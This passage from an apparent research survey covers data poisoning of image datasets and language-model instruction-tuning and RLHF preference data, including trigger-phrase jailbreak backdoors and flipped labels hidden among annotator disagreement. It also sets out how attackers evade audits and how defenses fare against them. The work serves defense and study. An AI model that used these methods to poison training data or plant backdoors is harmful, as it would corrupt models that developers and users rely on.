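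The judges rejected 7.5% of the labels on the random images. At that rate, they would still flag about 90,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. If an attacker had planted 100 poisons and the judges caught them all, about one in every 900 flagged images would be a poison.

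## Text and preference labels on which annotators disagree

Many labels on text have no single correct answer, whereas a truck labeled "deer" is clearly mislabeled. Whether a comment is hateful, or which of two chatbot answers is better, depends partly on the person judging. An attacker's label may therefore be one that an honest annotator could have chosen, which should strengthen the argument from natural errors.

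### How text gets its labels

When several people label a text, a lone dissenter may have clicked the wrong button. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore uses only items with at least four annotators, because two people rarely make the same random mistake.

Instruction tuning trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers combine many public datasets and also use requests from their own customers. One large collection lets anyone submit tasks. The answer to a classification request can be plainly wrong, but open-ended questions have no ground-truth label, as *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out, so the distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poison becomes less clear.

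A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a single person wrote each prompt and chose between the answers. SHP's labels come from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings. Some chatbots also learn from their users' upvotes and downvotes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user could teach such a model false facts that affect its answers to all users, without breaking the feedback system's rules.

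Developers often use these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to score answers, then train the chat model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the labeled pairs. Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, training may need no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that an attacker then has no such labels to poison.

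Reward models usually assume that people will sometimes disagree. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of two answers, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

$$\Pr(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

When the score difference is 1.1, three in four annotators choose answer $a$. The fourth hasn't made the kind of mistake that someone makes by labeling a photo of a truck "deer". An attacker who chooses $b$ gives the same answer as one in four honest annotators.

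### Measured disagreement

Published rates for preference data measure different things. *TaP* (2025) compares people's choices between answers to 300 prompts. *RLTHF* (2025) counts the labels that a trained model contradicts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies confident learning to five datasets.

Two other projects concern ratings of single texts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for people who contradict themselves when they rate similar items. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has new annotators judge whether prompts in a safety dataset are harmful.

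| Dataset | Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to 300 prompts | *TaP* | Two people choose differently | Just over 20% |
| HH-RLHF | *RLTHF* | Model prefers the rejected answer | 25% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | *RLTHF* | Model prefers the rejected answer | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Pan and colleagues | Confident learning flags the label | 39.0% |
| SHP | Pan and colleagues | Confident learning flags the label | 47.8% |
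| UltraFeedback | Pan and colleagues | Confident learning flags the label | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | Pan and colleagues | Confident learning flags the label | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Pan and colleagues | Confident learning flags the label | 1.4% |
| PRISM | Ghafouri and colleagues | One person's scores for similar items differ by 15 points or more out of 100 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | Ghafouri and colleagues | One person's scores for similar items differ by 15 points or more out of 100 | 35.7% |
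| WildGuardMix | *Paved with True Intents* | New annotators reverse "safe" or "harmful" | 27.5% |

The 39% and 48% are probably poor estimates of what share of the labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separate sample, but the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP only compare two answers, so a good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabeled. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of such labels.

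The 36% for PluriHarms is too high for a different reason, since some of the paired prompts actually differed in how harmful they were. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the paired scores were more than 15 points apart. One person even rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The 25% for HH-RLHF seems to include many real mistakes, because reversing the disputed labels produced a better chat model. But some of the disagreement can't be corrected. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses that people may read an ambiguous text differently or hold different values. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal, even with clear instructions. A reviewer who reverses one of these labels may only replace one person's opinion with another's.

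### Mislabeled examples in instruction tuning

Wan and colleagues ran an early test of mislabeled poisons in instruction-tuning data. They trained language models on ten datasets about sentiment and toxic comments, with roughly 500 examples each. They added 100 poisons, about 2% of the total, which were negative texts that contained a trigger phrase and were labeled positive. On tasks it had not trained on, the model then classified 92.8% of negative texts with the phrase as positive. With 100 correctly labeled poisons, the rate was 55.6%.

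To find the mislabeled poisons, Wan and colleagues ranked the training examples by loss. The result depended heavily on how long the model had trained before they measured the loss.

| Passes through the data | Share of the data removed to catch half the poisons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

After six passes, the filter was slightly worse than deleting examples at random, presumably because the model had learned the poisons. After two passes, it removed about 320 examples, of which 50 were poisons. Retraining without them reduced the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 35.2%, but also reduced ordinary accuracy by 3.0%.

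These poisons took longer to learn than ordinary examples, unlike the image triggers that models learn within a few passes, possibly because the language model had already learned a lot about sentiment and had to unlearn some of it to label an insulting text positive. Stopping training after two passes also limited the attack's effectiveness to 21.4%, but lowered accuracy by 4.5%.

Wan and colleagues don't report how many of the other examples the filter caught had wrong labels. But while looking for correctly labeled texts that a model would misread, they found many natural label errors and had to remove them by hand. A loss filter would probably flag the same kind of error.

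### Altered preference labels

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who marks the more harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger. With 212 pairs altered, or 0.5% of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, the smaller of two reward models preferred the safer answer 42.5% of the time on prompts with the trigger, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger didn't fall.

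The final chat model was much harder to poison. An attacker had to alter about 5% of the pairs, or 3% if the model trained for longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest, but did not test, that RLHF may resist poison because it already has to work with labels from annotators who often disagree. If so, disagreement makes poisoned pairs harder to find but also means the attacker needs more of them.

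They also assumed that nobody checks the labels, but their results allow a rough estimate of what a simple check would find. Suppose a defender flags every pair for which the poisoned reward model scores the rejected answer higher. The model did this on 25.5% of ordinary test pairs. At that rate, the check would flag around 10,800 honest labels in a training set of about 42,500 pairs. It would also flag 90 of the 212 poisons, if it caught them at the rate for triggered prompts. Only about one flagged pair in 120 would be a poison, and deleting all the flagged pairs would remove a quarter of the data.

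Some attacks are designed to be less noticeable. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, giving priority to pairs whose answers were about equally good overall, and tested 22 models. With the trigger present, the helpfulness scores given by a separate reward model fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. Without the trigger, the models behaved almost normally.

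A loss filter has little chance against such flips. *RLHFPoison* (2023) gives a formula for how much reversing a label changes a reward model's loss. If the originally preferred answer scores $d$ points higher than the other, the increase is

$$-\log\sigma(-d)-\bigl(-\log\sigma(d)\bigr)=d$$

When the two answers have nearly the same score, the wrong label costs the reward model almost nothing.

Training methods made for noisy labels may not help much either. On HH-RLHF, Fu and colleagues measured an average drop of 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with a version designed to tolerate wrong preferences. The drop was smaller with IPO, at 22.7 points, possibly because IPO overfits less. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier attack that flipped only 0.3% of the labels and got past conventional defenses.

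In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds preference pairs with new answers that promote or criticize a company or group. These pairs made up 1% of SHP and almost 5% of the HH-RLHF subset used. The poisoned reward models ranked the attacker's answers above the original good ones 80% to 95% of the time.

Many of these poisons hardly count as mislabeled. For the largest group of added pairs in SHP, a clean reward model agreed with the attacker's label 80% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary pairs. For another fifth of the added pairs, it agreed only 20% of the time, so a label audit might catch some of those. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider detection ineffective and suggest training the reward model on separate, trusted data. A clean reward model rarely picked the promotional answers unless most of the available answers were promotional.

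A newer defense doesn't try to find the poisons. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the pairs whose reversal could change the model most. For a simple type of model, they can calculate this before training:

$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x_i,a_i)-\psi(x_i,b_i)\rVert$$

Here $\psi$ turns a prompt $x_i$ and an answer into a feature vector, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two answers, and $\beta$ is a training setting. The score is the same whichever answer is labeled better, so honest disagreement between annotators can't change it.

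In the main test, an attacker flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs from SHP, and the defense deleted 48,000 pairs. When the attacker had flipped exactly the highest-scoring pairs, the deletion reduced the distance between the resulting model and a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a more targeted attack, the distance was only 9% smaller than with a similar method that kept all the data. With smaller attacks, losing the deleted data could do more harm than the poisons. The defense therefore looks least useful when the attacker flips only a small share of the pairs, which is when natural disagreement would hide the attack best.

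### What 0.5% does to the total

Suppose a dataset has 40,000 preference pairs, about as many as Rando and Tramèr used, and a second annotator would disagree with 25% of the labels. An attacker then reverses 200 labels, or 0.5%. One might expect the disagreement rate to rise to 25.5%, but some of the reversed labels were already in dispute, and the second annotator now agrees with them. If $d$ is the original rate and $q$ the share of labels reversed at random, the new rate is

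$$d'=d(1-q)+(1-d)q=d+q(1-2d)$$

For 25% and 0.5%, this gives 25.25%. The attacker can also choose which pairs to reverse.

| Pairs the attacker reverses | Disputed before, of 200 | Disputed after, of 200 | Disputed in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which everyone agrees | 0 | 200 | 10,200 (25.5%) |
| Random pairs | 50 | 150 | 10,100 (25.25%) |
| Toss-ups | 100 | 100 | 10,000 (25%) |

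Reversing toss-ups doesn't change the total. Reversing random pairs increases it by 100, barely more than its typical chance variation of about 87. The sampling formula used earlier for CIFAR-10 would require checking about 186,000 pairs, far more than the dataset contains.

At the 5% poisoning rate needed for the final chat model, the disagreement rate would rise to 27.5%, and about 1,900 checks would be enough if the auditor knew the normal rate exactly. An auditor is unlikely to know it exactly in practice. *TaP* compares its agreement rate of nearly 80% with a range of 60% to 75%, so an ordinary difference between two groups of annotators could easily be larger than the effect of the attack.

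### Looking for a shared phrase or topic

A defender can do much better by checking whether the disputed pairs have something in common. Suppose the 200 randomly chosen pairs all contain the attacker's trigger phrase. The next table compares the number of disputes among all pairs containing the phrase with the number expected without an attack.

| Pairs with the phrase | Expected disputes | Disputes after the attack | Typical chance variation |
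|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 150 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 600 | 19 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 61 |

The attack adds 100 disputes in every row, but they stand out only if the phrase is fairly rare. If the phrase appears in no other prompts, the check also works for toss-ups, because 100 of the 200 pairs would be disputed instead of 50. The defender doesn't need to know the phrase in advance, though testing thousands of phrases requires a stricter threshold.

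The check requires a second opinion on many pairs. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 25 of the poisons, and a second annotator would dispute about 19 of them, compared with about 6 of 25 ordinary pairs. A reward model trained on the same data would be cheaper than a second annotator but worse, since it may have learned to reproduce the attacker's labels.

Honest disagreement can also produce clusters of disputed labels, so finding a cluster doesn't prove an attack. In WildGuardMix, the new annotators changed "safe" to "harmful" for 18.7% of prompts written to disguise their intent, but for only 7.0% of the others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that differences between annotators often follow a pattern, and proposes that working conditions can also shift their labels. Honest disagreement can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that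 the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, which could look like an attempt to make a model more permissive.

An attacker may also not use a trigger phrase. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies attackers who can only reverse labels and describes a way to get the same reward model with fewer reversals. Without a trigger phrase to find, the defender would have to look for a shared topic or some less obvious feature.

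No study has measured how well an audit can tell poisoned preferences from real disagreement among annotators. Researchers usually imitate disagreement by reversing the preference labels on random pairs, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls a standard protocol. *PLC-DPO* (2026) does this for up to 30% of the pairs. Annotators presumably disagree mostly about close cases, but random reversals affect clear cases just as often.

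The attacks on HH-RLHF and SHP used real human labels. But HH-RLHF has only one annotator's choice per pair, and SHP has only the combined votes, so the labels don't show which honest choices another annotator would dispute. A proper test would need several independent labels for each pair. HelpSteer2 has 2,467 items with at least four annotators, but poisoning 0.5% of them would produce only about 12 poisoned items.

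## What happens after a wrong label is found

For each poison, a label audit has one of three outcomes:

1. The audit misses the wrong label, and the model trains on it.
2. A reviewer finds the wrong label, takes it for a mistake and leaves it in the dataset.
3. A reviewer finds the wrong label and corrects it or deletes the image.

If an attacker poisoned an image only by changing its label, correcting the label undoes the attack on that image, even if the reviewer doesn't suspect one.

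Correction may even help when the photo has patches in the corners, because the model then trains on an image that has the patches and the label "truck". Zeng and colleagues describe two backdoor removal methods that rely on a similar effect. Both add a trigger to clean images and train the model further, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

Mistaking a poisoned sample for an accidental labeling error matters mainly when people leave known errors uncorrected or when the attacker can try again. It also matters when an audit has found only part of an attack, because a reviewer who thinks the wrong labels are honest mistakes has little reason to look for more.

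### Why known errors stay in datasets

Most researchers still use ImageNet's 2012 labels, although several teams have published corrections. Volkov and colleagues note that different teams' corrections are inconsistent with each other. Scores on the new labels, which often allow several answers per image, also can't be compared directly with a decade of published results.

Researchers who test ordinary classifiers gain little by switching to the new labels. Although about one in eight of the original labels is wrong, the new ones raised the measured accuracy of classifiers trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percentage points, and that of the best classifier by only 0.05.

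This is good evidence that people tolerate known errors, but it concerns validation images, which are not used for training. A company with its own training data doesn't need to keep its labels comparable with old publications. It may still accept some errors from an outside labeling company, as *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* reports.

The expense of retraining is another reason to leave things as they are. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses cases where developers discover bad data after training a model and can't simply discard the model because of that expense. Correcting the dataset at that point doesn't change the model already in use.

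### How many remaining poisons are enough

An audit rarely finds every poison sample, so its success depends on what the remaining ones can do. Jha and colleagues measured FLIP's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of changed labels. The first three rows give results for ResNet-32 models.

| Trigger | 150 labels | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wave pattern | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
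| Patches in the corners | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Three altered pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| Faint wave pattern, VGG-19 model | 2.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |

If an audit removed 1,000 of 1,500 changed labels, the wave pattern could still work 87% of the time, going by the table. The real figure would probably be lower, because the 500 labels in the table are the ones FLIP ranked as most useful, and randomly selected labels made a much weaker attack. An audit leaves behind the labels that looked most plausible, which may not be the most useful.

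Attacks that put a trigger in the training images can still work after an audit removes most of the poisons. Goel and colleagues added a few white pixels to 500 CIFAR-10 images and gave them all the same label. They then removed a random share of the poisons and retrained the model. Retraining did not help until they had removed at least 80%, so about 100 poisons were enough to keep the backdoor working.

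They also swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, without adding a trigger. In this case, the model improved steadily as they removed more of the wrong labels. Partial cleanup can therefore help with ordinary confusion between classes but still leave a backdoor intact.

An attack on speech recordings also survived the removal of most of its poisons. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of spoken words and labeled them "left". One defense removed 70% of the poisons, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.75% to 99.51%. Another defense removed 99.72%, leaving about 15, and the rate fell to 0.25%, the same as with a perfect filter.

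The share of poisons removed can be misleading, because an audit that finds 95% of them leaves 5 out of 100 but 500 out of 10,000. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports counting the remaining poisons instead, including when developers fine-tune a language model. But further training on clean data could weaken the backdoor.

### Retraining after label-only attacks

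Dey and Islam deleted suspicious images from the datasets that FLIP had poisoned with 1,500 wrong labels, then trained new models on the rest. The next table gives the attack success rates of those models. The first three audits used features from the frozen encoder and each deleted the same number of images, about 6% of the dataset. SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned model's features, deleted 20%.

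| Audit before retraining | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Class averages | 0.2% | 24.3% |
| Neighbor check | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| SPECTRE | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| Original labels, no attack | 0.1% | 6.1% |

The class averages stopped the truck attack completely but only weakened the dog attack. Dey and Islam also tried labeling automobiles as trucks and cats as dogs, and about 24% of each attack's triggered images still fooled the retrained model. People often confuse these pairs of classes too, so the attacks that remained most effective were those whose wrong labels most resemble natural errors.

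A defender who checked only accuracy could easily miss what remains of the dog attack. After the deletion, the model's accuracy on ordinary images rose from 89.3% to 91.9%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained on the original labels.

Finding more poisons doesn't always help. In another test on dogs and cats, the attacker knew how the class-average audit scored images and chose wrong labels that the audit was likely to miss. The audit found 28.4% of these poisons, and the neighbor check found 45.0%. But after deletion and retraining, the attack success rates were 24.2% with the audit and 22.2% with the neighbor check, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing labels to evade the audit had already made the attack much weaker, which left less for deletion to prevent.

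For trucks and deer, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.2% when the attacker tried to avoid the audit by giving images only labels that most of their neighbors supported. The rate fell this far even when nothing was deleted, so this backdoor requires labels that look wrong.

Dey and Islam tested only deletion. They suggest trying relabeling next, which would also keep the images that an audit now throws away.

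### Poisons in a trusted set

A missed or tolerated poison sample can do more damage if it gets into a trusted set, the small collection of supposedly clean images that many defenses need. Zeng and colleagues put a few bad images into the trusted sets of five defenses.

| Defense | Bad images in the trusted set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisons caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
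| MNTD, which looks for backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, which trains on noisy labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The bad images in the last row had random wrong labels and no trigger, much like careless natural errors. Twenty of them lowered accuracy by nine points, whereas a single poison made the frequency detector useless. Treating a poison in a trusted set as another labeling mistake can therefore be harmful. Correcting its label probably wouldn't help the frequency detector, because the trigger would still be in the image.

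If 0.2% of a dataset is poisoned, a random set of 100 images has an 18% chance of containing at least one poison. At 3%, the chance is 95%. Reviewers as accurate as the professional labelers in the trial by Zeng and colleagues would reduce these chances to about 2% and 31%. Human review thus protects fairly well against a small attack but not a large one.

### What a defender can do after recognizing an attack

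A defender who recognizes some of the poisons can use them to repair a trained model. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) look for parameters that matter much more for the known poisons than for the rest of the data, then shrink those parameters. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100 to 1,000 poisons, and the defender knew between 10% and 100% of them.

The researchers measured how often the model classified triggered images correctly, compared with a model trained without any poisons. The average was 18% with no repair, 41% after removing the known poisons and retraining, and 94% with their method, which lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.4 percentage points. When the defender knew only one poison, the method still reached 68%, though the results varied widely.

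The method may not work for label-only attacks. Goel and colleagues found that an earlier version failed completely when cat and dog labels were swapped, apparently because no small group of parameters was responsible for the confusion. They also left open what happens when some of the supposed poisons are clean. A defender who can't separate poisons from natural errors would have this problem.

The search can also start when someone notices a wrong prediction, even if no one has noticed a wrong label. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to trace the prediction back to the training samples that caused it, which can work from a single affected test image. The defender then retrains the model without those samples.

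Recognizing an attack also lets the defender stop working with the attacker, who could otherwise keep trying. With a one-in-five chance of success per batch of labels, an attacker would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time. Changed labels that reviewers miss can also accumulate. If an attacker changes 150 labels in each batch and reviewers correct 90% of them, 300 changed labels remain after 20 batches.

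Repeated attempts may also teach the attacker which labels get through. In the simulation by Dey and Islam, an attacker could place 579 wrong labels below a strict limit on the class-average score, but only 5 below the same limit on the neighbor score. Learning which check the defender uses would therefore help the attacker.

### Signs of intent

Reviewers can look for an attacker by counting each contributor's errors. Suppose 100 workers label 500 images each, and reviewers can identify every wrong label. The table shows how many errors they would find per worker if an attack added 100 deliberate ones.

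| Natural error rate | Honest worker | One attacker with 100 deliberate errors | Each of 20 attackers with 5 deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 3 | 102 | 8 |
| 12% | 60 | 148 | 64 |

A single attacker would stand out at either error rate. Twenty attackers working together would still look suspicious in the cleaner dataset, but not in the noisier one, where an honest worker's error count typically varies by about seven. A high error count could also come from a careless worker, so reviewers would also need to look at the kinds of mistakes.

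Some projects, including CIFAR-10N and the new ImageNet labels, already check contributors for quality. There seems to be no published account of a labeling company using such checks to identify a poisoning attack. Dawson and Polikar's filter for dishonest labelers is the closest example, but they tested it on simulated labelers.

Errors can also reveal an attack when they are concentrated in the target class. The defense by Thebaud and colleagues grouped similar recordings and deleted those with a minority label in their group. About 66% of the deleted recordings had the label "left", which correctly suggested that this was the target class. Limiting the deletions to that class reduced the loss of clean recordings from 5.5% to 0.26%.

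The shortcut of cleaning only one class failed when the attacker poisoned only recordings of the word "no", which gave about 310 poisons instead of 5,407. False alarms in another class outnumbered the poisons, so the defense cleaned the wrong class and left every poison in place. The attack then succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 0.25% when the defense deleted suspects from all classes.

Even a real concentration of wrong labels doesn't prove intent. Goel and colleagues point out that annotators can systematically swap two classes because they misunderstand the guidelines. Asking the annotators how they read the instructions might settle the matter faster than any statistical test.

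A shared pattern is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, especially if it is unrelated to the class. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for such patterns in collections of images and text. One of its measures looks for phrases that recur across the collection. Another removes a phrase from a caption and checks whether the rest is a better fit with the captions of similar images. If an attacker has added the same phrase to captions of unrelated images, both measures should make those captions look suspicious.

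Across 19 attack setups, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. It also removed examples from datasets that contained no poisons, because ordinary captions repeat phrases too. A defender could use the list of removed examples to decide what to inspect, but the list doesn't prove that someone attacked the dataset.
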